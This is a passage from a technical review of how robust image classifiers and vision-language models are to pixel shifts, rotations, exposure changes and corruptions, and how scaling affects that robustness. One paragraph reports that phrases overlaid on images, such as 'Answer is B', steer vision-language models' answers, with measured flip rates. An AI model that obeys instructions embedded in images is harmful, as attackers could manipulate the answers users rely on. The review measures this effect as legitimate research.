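The crop does not have to be centred on the object, as long as the method chooses it consistently. One version scores each crop by multiplying it by a fixed random pattern, adding up the result and taking the remainder after division by a set number. Another scores crops with a "Mexican hat" filter, which responds to regions brighter or darker than their surroundings. Both consider only crops that score higher than their eight neighbours.

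The guarantee comes from counting crops. A photograph $n$ pixels wide and high contains $(n-k+1)^2$ crops of width and height $k$. If the view can move by up to $\Delta$ pixels in each direction, the shifted versions together contain $(n-k+1+2\Delta)^2$ crops, of which $(n-k+1-2\Delta)^2$ appear in every version. If the highest-scoring crop of all is one of these shared crops, every version selects it. Assuming that this crop is equally likely to be anywhere, we get

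$$P(\text{same output under every shift}) \ge \left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2.$$

The experiments used 140-pixel crops from 224-pixel images. The lower bound on stability is $(83/87)^2$, or 91.0%, for one-pixel shifts and $(67/103)^2$, or 42.3%, for shifts of up to nine pixels. Actual stability was usually much higher, because a network often gives the same label to two different crops.

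With the random pattern, DINOv2's accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.7%, and its consistency under random one-pixel shifts rose from 97.6% to 99.5%. The share of images whose label could change under some one-pixel shift fell from 6.55% to 1.32%, and the share whose nearest image could change fell from 37.6% to 5.3%. The Mexican hat filter gave similar stability and an accuracy of 82.4%. ConvNeXt-L lost more accuracy, falling from 83.5% to between 78.1% and 78.9%.

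Larger crops preserve more of the scene but weaken the guarantee. Shifman and Weiss expect no loss of accuracy if the method selects a standard 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel image, but their formula then gives a bound of only $(31/35)^2$, or 78%, for a one-pixel shift.

The guarantee also holds only on average, not for any particular photograph, and it depends on the assumption about where the best crop lies. It requires the shared pixels to be identical, as they are when software cuts two crops from one file. Two photographs taken a moment apart have different sensor noise, which changes every score slightly and could change which crop scores highest. The method does not handle shifts of a fraction of a pixel either.

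The guarantee is much stronger for circular shifts if the window can also wrap around the edges. The set of possible crops then stays the same under any whole-pixel shift, so the method always selects the same crop. In this setting, DINOv2 had 100% consistency, with an accuracy of 83.9% using the Mexican hat filter.

### Answers from vision-language models

A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text, so a shift must pass through both an image encoder and a language model to change an answer. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) found that the language model often does not absorb small differences. In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "yes" when asked whether a picture contained two monarch butterflies, but "no" after a circular shift of two pixels to the left. The probability of "yes" swung widely across nearby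 shifts, so this was more than a slight movement around 50%.

Their main test of commercial models used 560 images from NaturalBench, a set of questions with short fixed answers such as yes or no. They shifted each image sideways by 4, 8, 12 or 16 pixels in either direction, with wrap-around. At least one of the eight shifts changed GPT-4o's answer on 19% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 17%. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time and Gemini's 7%.

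If every shift had an independent 8% chance of changing GPT-4o's answer, the answer would change at least once for about 49% of images, rather than 19%. The changes are instead concentrated in certain questions. For an affected image, the answer changed on between three and four of the eight shifts on average.

Some of those fragile questions may be ones where the model gives its top answers nearly equal probability. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off sampling, the random choice of words, but a hosted model's output can still vary slightly between identical requests, and this variation would also affect such questions most. A circular shift can also leave a person at the edge of the picture partly on one side and partly on the other, which could change the correct answer to a counting question.

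Wrap-around may explain part of the variation by topic. On SeedBench, another set of questions about images, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of counting questions and 31% of questions about text, but only 14% of questions about the overall scene. Wrap-around is less likely to matter for text, since most text presumably lies away from the edges. A better explanation for text seems to be that reading it depends on fine detail.

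The commercial models were no more stable than much smaller open ones. On the full NaturalBench set, the share of images with at least one changed answer was 11% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 14% for Phi-3.5-Vision and InternVL, 17% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 24% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The comparison is imperfect, partly because the commercial models were tested on fewer images. LLaVA-1.5 also shrinks its input to 336 pixels, so a 4-pixel shift of a 1,024-pixel picture is only about 1.3 pixels when it reaches the encoder.

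Stable answers are more likely to be correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 78.7% of the NaturalBench questions correctly overall, and 88% of those on which its answer stayed the same when the image was changed. Its answers were stable on about 71% of questions, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on the remaining 29%, not far above guessing between two options.

The stability of small models' answers helped to predict whether Gemini 2.0 Flash was right. Rosenfeld and colleagues trained a linear classifier on which changes had altered the small models' answers. It identified 40% of Gemini's correct answers with 92% precision, compared with 21% at the same precision using Gemini's own confidence. Gemini was right 82% of the time overall, so the gain is useful but not dramatic. The result also suggests that some of the same pictures are fragile for different models.

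### Broken answers, repaired answers and model size

Most changed answers can disappear from an accuracy score. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, applied the same set of sideways shifts to Qwen3-VL-2B and recorded whether each answer was right before and after. Their results for 27,944 shifted pictures from SEEDBench (another spelling of SeedBench) were:

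| Before the shift | After the shift | Count |
|---|---|---|
| right | right | 16,538 |
| right | wrong | 694 |
| wrong | right | 618 |
| wrong | wrong | 10,094 |

Shifting the images changed about 6.2% of answers but lowered accuracy by less than 0.3 percentage points, because 694 answers went from right to wrong and 618 went from wrong to right. Those two groups made up roughly 4.7% of all answers, and most of the other changes were from one wrong option to another. At least one shift changed the answer on 16.8% of images.

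Wani and colleagues calculated the probability that the model assigned to each listed option and took the most probable one as its answer, so random wording cannot explain these flips. They also checked whether the altered pictures might have different correct answers. On 100 images from another dataset, slight blur changed 8.0% of answers and JPEG compression changed 7.4%, although neither can move an object or change how many there are.

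Shifting an image moved the embedding of the model's freely worded answer by only about 4% of the typical distance between the embeddings for two unrelated images. This would not matter for most images, but it was enough to change the answer when two options were nearly tied.

Wani and colleagues conclude that larger models are no more robust, and often less so. In each of the three families below, the largest model listed is more accurate than the smallest and has more affected images. The trend is not steady, since Qwen3-VL-8B has fewer affected images than the 4B version:

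| Model | Accuracy | Answers changed by text instructing the model | Images changed by any alteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 61.7% | 19.2% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.4% | 27.0% | 47.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.7% | 19.6% | 39.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | 33.0% | 7.6% | 19.9% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 55.9% | 8.7% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 47.0% | 20.3% | 47.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 53.0% | 31.6% | 67.1% |

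The last column includes text overlays, so it is not a measure of small shifts. A model may treat overlaid phrases such as "Answer is B" as instructions. To separate this effect from obstruction, Wani and colleagues also tried boxes of random letters and empty boxes. On Qwen3-VL-2B, the instructions changed 19.2% of answers, random letters 6.4% and empty boxes 4.3%. The effect was larger in Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, where overlays changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers on 92% of images. A larger model may read such text better and follow it more often, which is a security problem but has little to do with one-pixel shifts.

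The comparison is cleaner for Gemma-3 because Wani and colleagues report its results under shifts separately. On SEEDBench, at least one shift changed the answer on 22.9% of images for the 4B model and 35.5% for the 12B model. On MMMU, a set of university-level questions, the figures were 19.8% and 23.4%. This is decent evidence that increasing Gemma-3's size did not make it more stable, though it covers only two models.

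Gemma's reported accuracies are less reliable than its flip rates. The published counts of right and wrong answers for the 4B model on SEEDBench imply an accuracy of about 23%, not the stated 47%. That is roughly what guessing among four options would give. The discrepancy does not affect the flip rates, which do not depend on which answers are correct, but it weakens the claim that Gemma became more accurate and less stable at the same time.

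A very weak model can look stable because it largely ignores the picture, so its answer is unlikely to change when the picture moves. LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B had the fewest affected images in the table, but its accuracy was only 33%. Qwen3-VL-2B and 4B were both well above chance, so comparing them avoids this problem, but the result includes the overlays. Wani and colleagues set aside the 32B version, whose accuracy was only 44.1% with their scoring method.

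Together, these results are much stronger evidence against the claim that increasing model size reliably fixes shift sensitivity than for the claim that larger models are more sensitive. They also differ from Gruver and colleagues' finding that larger vision transformers respond less to tiny shifts, but that study tested image classifiers and measured the average sensitivity of their scores. In a vision-language model, the language model adds another stage at which a small difference can change the answer.

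### Rotations of 30 degrees and of a few degrees

Both sets of experiments on vision-language models included rotations, but these were 30 degrees in either direction, which is easy to notice. In Rosenfeld and colleagues' tests, the rotations changed at least one of GPT-4o's answers on 15% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's on 16%. Wani and colleagues found changes on 16.6% of images for Qwen3-VL-2B. These totals are similar to those for shifts, although each image had only two rotations and eight shifts. A single rotation changed Qwen3-VL-2B's answer 12.2% of the time, about twice as often as a single shift.

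A large rotation can change the correct answer to some questions, such as whether an arrow points upwards. Rosenfeld and colleagues therefore separated questions that depend on orientation from those that do not, and rotated the pictures through a full circle in steps of 30 degrees. Answers to the orientation questions changed more often, as they should. But many answers also changed on questions that do not depend on orientation, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit.

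The best evidence here on rotations that a badly aligned camera might produce comes from medical images. In *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026) rotated X-rays, CT scans, endoscopy pictures and similar images by 1.5 to 4 degrees. They filled the corners by reflection and cropped to the centre so that no black wedges appeared at the edges. At least one rotation changed Qwen3-VL-8B's answer on 57% of 192 questions and Gemma-3-12B's on 63% of 200.

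These percentages are high partly because each answer had many chances to change. Jung and colleagues tried up to 15 random rotations per question, stopping once the answer changed. If every question were equally fragile, a flip rate of about 5.5% per rotation would be enough to affect 57% of questions. If some questions are much more fragile than others, as in the shift tests, the average rate per rotation must be higher.

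The questions were also hard, because Jung and colleagues had removed those that a model could answer without seeing the image. Medical images are also unlike most web photographs. For both reasons, the rates are probably higher than they would be for everyday photos. But they are hard to attribute to noise, because the open models ran without random sampling, and repeating one complete experiment reproduced all 1,040 responses exactly.

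Reasoning at length may make outputs less stable. In these tests the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, and their responses often began with the same words even after the image changed. In one robot scene, Qwen3-VL-8B's responses first differed at "a new task" and "another task". Both phrases were sensible, but the responses then reached different conclusions about what the robot should do. Jung and colleagues compared responses word by word and found that they usually diverged where the two likeliest next tokens (words or parts of words) had similar probabilities. The probabilities were less than 0.3 apart at 93% of the points where responses diverged, compared with 12% of other points.

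The proposed remedy, FlipDir, estimates which directions of change in the model's internal representations tend to accompany a changed answer. It then weakens those directions whenever the model's next-token prediction is uncertain. For Qwen3-VL-8B on rotated medical images, this restored 56.4% of the answers that rotation had changed and preserved 81.8% of the answers that rotation had left unchanged. The net effect depends on how often rotation changes answers in use. If it changed 100 out of 1,000, FlipDir would restore about 56 of them but alter about 164 of the other 900. At these rates, FlipDir would restore more answers than it disturbed only if rotation changed more than about 24% of answers.

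Under the same rotations, classifiers built on CLIP or DINO could behave quite differently from models that write out their reasoning. They choose a label using one comparison between embeddings or one linear layer, rather than generating hundreds of words in which a small difference can grow. Gruver and colleagues report averages for very small rotations, which don't show how many labels would change at 2 or 4 degrees.

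### Newer models and ordinary inconsistency

Jung and colleagues also tested two commercial models from 2026 by changing exposure instead of position, making physics pictures lighter or darker by roughly half a photographic stop. With 15 such changes per question, GPT-5.5 gave a different answer at least once on 9.6% of questions and Claude Opus 4.8 on 21.7%. Both answered more than 90% of the original questions correctly. The rates for the less accurate Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B were 47.6% and 62.4%.

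Changing the exposure doesn't move any objects in the image, so these figures are only indirect evidence about shifts. They may also include output changes unrelated to the image. A hosted model can answer the same question differently when asked twice, and with 15 requests there are many chances for this to happen.

Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, provide a useful estimate of that ordinary inconsistency. In November 2026, they published results for 18 recent models on 544 questions that people find easy, of which 316 included an image. Each model answered every question six times with nothing changed. If $c$ of the six answers are right, the chance that four answers drawn from them include at least one right answer is

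$$\text{pass@}4 = 1 - \binom{6-c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4},$$

and the chance that all four are right is

$$\text{pass\textasciicircum}4 = \binom{c}{4}\Big/\binom{6}{4}.$$

The difference is the chance that four identical requests produce a mixture of right and wrong answers. A question with five right answers out of six, for instance, has a pass@4 of 1 and a pass^4 of 5/15, so four requests would give mixed results two thirds of the time. Averaged over all the questions, the results for five of the models were:

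| Model | Right on one request | Right at least once in four | Right all four times | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 3.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 6.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 24.5% |

The last column omits changes from one wrong answer to another, and its figures would presumably rise with more than four requests. GPT-6.2 Astra answered repeated requests so consistently that even a small effect of shifting would be noticeable. For GPT-6 Luna, a shift test would mean little unless the testers also sent the original picture as many times as the shifted ones. Jung and colleagues tested different models on different questions, so one cannot simply subtract these rates from the exposure results.

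Kelly and colleagues grouped questions into families of four that required the same skill but differed in details such as names, wording or visual layout. They did not shift or rotate images by small amounts. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model, had a 92.4% chance of answering all 16 requests correctly when each of a family's four questions was asked four times. Claude Fable 5.2 had a 73.7% chance, despite answering 93.4% of single requests correctly. The edits could change the correct answer, so a model that failed one version had not necessarily changed its answer. Still, the gap between Claude Fable 5.2's two figures shows that a model with high average accuracy can be much less reliable across a set of closely related questions.

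About 73% of wrong answers came from errors of visual perception, particularly misjudged positions and directions, and miscounted objects. More reasoning helped little with these errors. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning from high to low, its chance of getting an entire family right fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and algorithmic questions but only 3.1 points on vision questions.

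The developers kept only questions on which at least one earlier model had failed, so the questions were not a random sample of everyday requests. They still show that some failures come from particular pictures or wordings rather than random variation between requests. In one family about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts. The other three versions together produced 11 wrong answers.

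## Whether corruption failures shrink as models, data and training grow

A vision model can be scaled up by adding parameters, training on more images, or training for longer on the same images. CLIP made 32 passes over 400 million image-text pairs, or about 12.8 billion pairs in all. One pass over 12.8 billion different pairs would be an equally long training run with 32 times as much data. Developers tend to increase all three together, which makes it hard to tell what helped. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 image classifiers and found a correlation of 0.59 between model size and training set size. The most useful comparisons change one of these two and keep the other fixed.

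### More parameters

For ImageNet-C, Zimmerli and colleagues report the share of clean accuracy that a model loses. If $A_0$ is its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and $A_s$ its accuracy at severity $s$, the loss is

$$L_s = \frac{A_0 - A_s}{A_0}.$$

A model that falls from 80% to 60% has lost 25% of its accuracy. Because this is a net loss, it understates the harmful flips. On other tests, where Zimmerli and colleagues could pair each altered image with its original, this shortcut was about 3 points too low on average. They estimated each $A_s$ from 100,000 images drawn at random from all 19 corruptions (the standard 15 and the four meant for tuning).

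The four sizes of DINOv2 give a fairly clean test of parameters, since all of them rest on the same 142 million images.

| DINOv2 model | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Lost at severity 1 | Lost at severity 3 | Lost at severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 23 | 80.9% | 9.2% | 24.9% | 53.3% |
| Base | 87 | 84.4% | 6.0% | 16.2% | 38.4% |
| Large | 306 | 86.2% | 3.6% | 9.2% | 23.4% |
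| Giant | 1,140 | 86.7% | 3.3% | 7.9% | 19.0% |

These losses imply that accuracy at the highest severity rises from about 38% for the smallest model to 70% for the largest, while clean accuracy rises by only 5.8 points. The odds of a right answer grow by a factor of about 1.5 on clean images and 3.9 on the most corrupted ones. Most of the gain comes before the step from the large model to the giant one. However, Oquab and colleagues distilled the smaller DINOv2 models from the giant one, so the four did not learn in quite the same way.

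Size helped contrastive models too. Of two CLIP models trained on the same two billion filtered image-text pairs, the one with a ViT-B/16 encoder lost 33.3% of its clean accuracy on average, while the one with the larger ViT-L/14 lost 22.0%.

Larger models are usually more accurate on unaltered images, and Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, asked whether that explains their robustness. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then strengthened one of 14 changes step by step. Eight of the changes are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are weather or airborne dirt, such as snow, fog or a sandstorm. They scored each model by how many errors the changes added, relative to the number added for AlexNet, much as Hendrycks and Dietterich do in relative mCE. In the DeiT-3 family, vision transformers trained only on ImageNet's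 labels, the huge model lost less accuracy than the small one, with a score of 0.583 compared with 0.747.

They then calculated a partial correlation, which estimates how two quantities vary together once a third is held constant. For model size $x$, shifted accuracy $y$ and clean accuracy $z$, it is

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}},$$

where each $r$ on the right is an ordinary correlation. For DeiT-3 it came to −0.358. At equal clean accuracy, in other words, the larger models tended to do slightly worse on the shifted images. Dünkel and colleagues conclude that higher clean accuracy explains the improvement and extra parameters do not.

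Clean accuracy probably explains only part of the benefit of size, and for DINOv2 on ImageNet-C that part looks fairly small. DeiT-3 has only five sizes, and its small and huge models both label 92% of the unaltered generated pictures correctly, but at the strongest shift they score 77% and 81%. Accuracy on the unaltered pictures can't account for that difference, although higher accuracy on harder photographs might.

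Increasing model size also stops helping at some point. On the generated pictures, DINOv2's score improved from 0.639 for the small model to 0.349 for the large one, then worsened to 0.431 for the giant one. The absolute values may make DINOv2 look better than it is, because Dünkel and colleagues used DINOv2 and CLIP embeddings to remove pictures that no longer showed the right object.

### Embeddings that move and labels that change

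Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, reached a less favourable result for large CLIP models, but they measured something else. They took six encoders (four CLIP models and two DINOv2 models) and asked how far an image's embedding moves under nine corruptions, each at five strengths. Their measure is the radius of the smallest ball that encloses the embeddings of the original image and all its corrupted versions:

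$$R(x) = \min_{c}\,\max_{k}\,\lVert f(P(x,k)) - c \rVert.$$

Here $P(x,k)$ is image $x$ corrupted at strength $k$, $f$ maps an image to its embedding, rescaled to length 1, and $c$ is the centre of the ball. The radius is 0 if the embedding never moves and 1 if the embeddings spread evenly in all directions. Under JPEG compression, the average radius on ImageNet was 0.084 for CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.038 for the DINOv2 model of the same size. Under defocus blur, DINOv2 had the larger radius, at 0.146 compared with 0.108 for CLIP.

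Liu and colleagues found that corruptions moved embeddings more in the larger CLIP models than in the smaller ones, with a few exceptions among the ResNets. In DINOv2, every corruption moved them less in the giant model than in the large one. These results do not show that larger CLIP models make more mistakes, because Liu and colleagues measured accuracy for only one model in each family. Zimmerli and colleagues found that a larger CLIP model lost less accuracy. On ImageNet-C, OpenAI's small CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 35.6% of its clean accuracy, and its ViT-L/14, trained on the same 400 million pairs, lost 24.8%.

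Both findings can be right, because a label depends on where the embedding lies relative to the class boundaries. In a hypothetical example, encoder A places dogs and wolves 60 degrees apart, with the boundary halfway between them. Blur turns a dog's embedding 20 degrees towards the wolves, so the label stays "dog". Encoder B places the classes only 20 degrees apart, and the same blur turns the embedding 12 degrees, across the boundary. Two embeddings separated by an angle $\theta$ fit in a ball of radius $\sin(\theta/2)$, so the radius is 0.17 for A and 0.10 for B. B looks more robust by this measure, even though only B misclassifies the blurred image.

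A fine-tuning experiment by Liu and colleagues provides an extreme case. They trained a copy $f'$ of CLIP's image encoder on 20,000 ImageNet pictures to minimise the average of

$$-\cos\big(f'(x),\,f'(P(x,k))\big) - \lambda\cos\big(f(x),\,f'(x)\big).$$

The left-hand term trains the encoder to give an image and its JPEG-compressed version the same embedding, and the other trains it to stay close to the original CLIP. With $\lambda = 0$, the radius shrank to 0.01 but zero-shot accuracy fell to 0.16%, barely above chance, which shows that an encoder can make its embeddings stable by making them useless. With $\lambda = 1$, the radius was 0.06 and accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 68.4% for the original, so a moderate gain in stability barely reduced accuracy.

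Within a single model, corruptions that move the embeddings more tend to reduce accuracy more. Across the nine corruptions on ImageNet, the correlation between average radius and average accuracy loss was 0.92 for zero-shot CLIP ViT-L/14 and 0.89 for a linear probe on the giant DINOv2. The match isn't exact, since CLIP's embeddings moved most under defocus blur but its accuracy fell most under frosted-glass blur. The table gives the losses in percentage points on ImageNet and on Food101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes.

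| Corruption | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.3 | 2.0 | 4.6 | 2.9 |
| Brightness | 2.1 | 0.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 |
| Contrast | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 2.3 |
| Defocus blur | 8.3 | 4.4 | 10.3 | 7.1 |
| Elastic stretching | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 | 4.5 |
| Fog | 2.4 | 0.5 | 3.7 | 3.2 |
| Frost | 7.0 | 3.0 | 12.7 | 9.1 |
| Gaussian noise | 2.4 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 4.4 |
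| Glass blur | 9.4 | 3.7 | 9.1 | 6.8 |

On ImageNet, glass blur lowered CLIP's accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0%, while DINOv2's largest drop was from 86.6% to 82.2%, under defocus blur. These figures are averages over moderate corruption strengths (JPEG quality from 30 to 70, for instance), so neither model is close to breaking down. CLIP lost more than twice as much as DINOv2 on average, but it started from much lower accuracy, used a zero-shot classifier and had about a quarter of the parameters. On Food101, where both models label more than 90% of clean images correctly, the average losses were much closer, at 6.1 points for CLIP and 4.8 for DINOv2.

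### More images

Zimmerli and colleagues' results compare large vision transformers, including CLIP models and a classifier trained on ImageNet-21k, the full ImageNet collection of about 14 million pictures. If the number of training images mattered most, the CLIP models should easily beat that classifier. The last five columns give the share of clean accuracy lost at each severity, so lower is better.

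| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT-L/16 | 14 million | 85.0 | 7.7 | 13.1 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 41.3 |
| BEiT-L/16 | 14 million | 87.2 | 4.6 | 7.9 | 10.5 | 15.6 | 25.4 |
| CLIP, OpenAI | 400 million | 70.8 | 8.7 | 15.6 | 21.9 | 32.1 | 45.5 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP | 400 million | 72.3 | 10.4 | 18.7 | 25.8 | 37.9 | 51.6 |
| CLIP, MetaCLIP | 2.5 billion | 74.2 | 8.5 | 16.1 | 22.0 | 32.4 | 45.5 |
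| CLIP, DataComp | 1.4 billion | 76.9 | 7.2 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 28.3 | 40.8 |
| CLIP, DFN | 2 billion | 78.9 | 6.7 | 13.5 | 19.3 | 28.7 | 41.6 |
| CLIP, EVA-02 | 2 billion | 77.4 | 5.4 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 19.4 | 29.6 |

The supervised model lost a smaller share of its accuracy than OpenAI's CLIP at every severity, though it was trained on about one twenty-ninth as many images. The DataComp and DFN models, trained on at least a hundred times as many images as the supervised model, lost roughly the same share as it did. Because the supervised model was more accurate on uncorrupted images, it was also more accurate at severity 5, classifying about 50% of images correctly, compared with 46% for both DataComp and DFN. Only EVA-02 did clearly better than the supervised model, and it differs from the others in architecture and training recipe as well as data mixture.

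This is good evidence that a hundredfold increase in images doesn't guarantee robustness to these corruptions, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the images. The supervised model was fine-tuned on ImageNet labels at a resolution of 384 pixels, whereas the CLIP models were tested zero-shot. The CLIP models' lower clean accuracy may also have made them less stable, as it seems to under small shifts.

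Resolution probably isn't the main reason. BEiT, which learned to predict hidden patches of ImageNet-21k images before it saw their labels, took 224-pixel images and still lost less than any of the CLIP models. Among smaller encoders with 224-pixel images and 16-pixel patches, a supervised ViT-B lost 25.1% on average, while SigLIP, a contrastive model that Zimmerli and colleagues say was trained on 22 billion images, lost 37.5%.

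Zero-shot classification doesn't seem to fully explain the larger accuracy losses either. Zimmerli and colleagues also trained a linear probe on PaliGemma, a vision-language model with about as much training data as SigLIP. The probe reached 83.7% on clean ImageNet, nearly level with the supervised ViT-L, but lost 32.2% of that accuracy on ImageNet-C, while the ViT-L lost 21.3% of its own. The comparison is imperfect because ImageNet training adjusted the whole supervised network but only the last layer on top of PaliGemma.

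More data helps when other things stay nearly the same. Going from 400 million to 2.5 billion MetaCLIP images cut the average loss from 28.9% to 24.9%. But OpenAI's 400 million images gave 24.8%, so a different choice of images reduced the loss as much as a sixfold increase in their number. For the small ViT-B/32, going from 400 million to two billion LAION images reduced the loss only from 38.4% to 37.5%. DINOv3 fits this pattern, with a lower ImageNet-C error than SigLIP 2 despite far fewer images.

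Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted a formula to all 36 models that relates the loss to the numbers of parameters and images. In this formula, ten times as many parameters lowers the loss by 12.5 points, and ten times as many images lowers it by only 0.5. Both figures are averages over ImageNet-C and five other kinds of test, including drawings and pictures covered with geometric patterns, so they aren't estimates for corruptions alone.

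Training on web data also did little for corruption robustness in earlier models. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2024) compared OpenAI's earlier CLIP models with ImageNet classifiers of the same architecture. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings and other renditions, a ResNet-50 scored 60.5% with CLIP training and 35.1% with ImageNet training. CLIP brought no improvement on ImageNet-C or on a companion test of image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame.

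Web data looks much better on CNS-Bench. Dünkel and colleagues tested three ViT-B/16 models that all finished training on ImageNet's labels, which removes the zero-shot problem. The relative error was 0.926 with no other training data, 0.722 after pretraining on ImageNet-21k, and 0.482 after CLIP's pretraining on 400 million image-text pairs. CLIP was used to help filter the benchmark's images, which may have improved its score, and the models differ in training method as well as data. Most of the benchmark's changes are also styles, such as cartoons and tattoos, that are common in web crawls. Zimmerli and colleagues suggest that large collections contain many artistic images but few with ImageNet-C's kinds of damage. Li and colleagues did find such damage in LAION, so it is probably just rarer than artistic images.

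### Longer training

Training for longer is a separate question, and the evidence here comes from much smaller models. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, followed the layers of a ResNet-18 through training and compared their outputs for clean and corrupted images. They used a measure called centred kernel alignment, whose usual linear form is

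$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\;\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}.$$

Each row of $X$ is a layer's output for a clean image, and the matching row of $Y$ is its output for the corrupted version. Both matrices have each column's average subtracted, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The result is 1 if corruption leaves the pattern of similarities between images intact. In the layers nearest the input, this value was highest early in training and then declined, more so under severe corruption. In deeper layers, it rose and fell without a clear trend.

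Yang and colleagues tried two ways to preserve what the early layers lose later in training. One freezes those layers after a few epochs (passes through the training set) and trains only the rest. The other trains normally for a while, resets the early layers to their weights from an earlier epoch, and then trains them with a much smaller learning rate as the rest of training continues. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, freezing raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.5%, and resetting raised it to 43.1%. Adding these methods to others, such as dropout, lowered clean accuracy by about two points in most combinations.

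Resetting helped some networks much more than others. On a 100-class version of ImageNet-C, it lowered the mean corruption error of a wide ResNet-50 from 88.3 to 71.8, but that of the small MobileNetV2 only from 95.8 to 93.4.

Their explanation, that robust features emerge early and then fade, fits one of their results poorly. When they varied when they froze the early layers of a ResNet-18, from epoch 0 to epoch 40, every choice beat ordinary training, and freezing earlier was marginally better. At epoch 0 the early layers still have random weights. The experiments are therefore better evidence that continued training of the early layers does some harm than that the first few epochs produce something valuable.

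This does not show that longer training makes a whole network worse on corrupted images, because the deeper layers may improve by more than the early ones lose. The effect also may not carry over to web-scale training. These networks saw the same 1.28 million photographs 90 times, while a model trained on billions of images sees each one far less often and has less opportunity to fit its fine detail. The finding is a reason to measure corruption errors at several points in a long run instead of assuming that they fall with the training loss.

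### What hurts recent vision-language models most

Current vision-language models add billions of parameters in the language model, which cannot restore detail that the image encoder has lost. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tests nine of these models under 133 conditions, made up of 42 image alterations at three strengths each and seven that are either on or off, such as turning the picture upside down. The table gives their results on 869 questions from MMBench, a multiple-choice test that depends heavily on the image. A severe failure is a loss of more than a tenth of the model's accuracy on unaltered images.

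| Model | Clean accuracy | Largest loss (points) | Alterations causing severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 88.4% | 26.3 | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 90.2% | 30.2 | 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 90.7% | 29.4 | 3.8% |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 86.3% | 30.5 | 9.8% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 89.1% | 31.7 | 8.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 86.6% | 29.4 | 9.0% |
| Molmo2-4B | 88.5% | 33.1 | 4.5% |
| Molmo2-8B | 88.4% | 33.9 | 4.5% |
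| Gemma-3-12B | 85.3% | 32.1 | 8.3% |

Severe failures don't track the number of parameters. The smallest Qwen model has as few severe failures as the largest, and every InternVL model has at least about twice as many as the Qwen models. The 30B model is a weaker test of size than its name suggests, because it uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time. The larger InternVL and Molmo models did lose slightly less than the smaller ones, averaged over all the alterations. But as with the small shifts, adding parameters to a vision-language model does not reliably help.

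Upsampling, elastic stretching and zoom blur did the most damage, in that order. Saxena and colleagues divided the losses by the benefit of having an image, which they measured by asking the same questions without it. On MMBench, the image added 46.7 points on average. The strongest upsampling removed 65.6% of that benefit, the strongest elastic stretching 53.8% and the strongest zoom blur 24.7%. On MMMU-Pro, a variant of MMMU, zoom blur was the worst and removed 77.6% of the benefit, but the image added only 11.9 points there, so the loss was about 9 points.

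How bad an image looks to a person is a poor guide to how much a model's score will drop. Mild glass blur lowered the MMBench score by 8.1 points, while a drastic reduction in brightness lowered it by 1.6. Glass blur did less harm at its stronger settings than at the mild one. This is odd, since a stronger blur should destroy more information, and it may be related to how the program sets the three levels.

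Saxena and colleagues suspect the patch grid is responsible, because stretching and resampling change the contents of each patch in ways that a brightness change does not. They didn't test this explanation, but it is consistent with Liu and colleagues' results for bare encoders, where blur did far more damage than changes in brightness or contrast.

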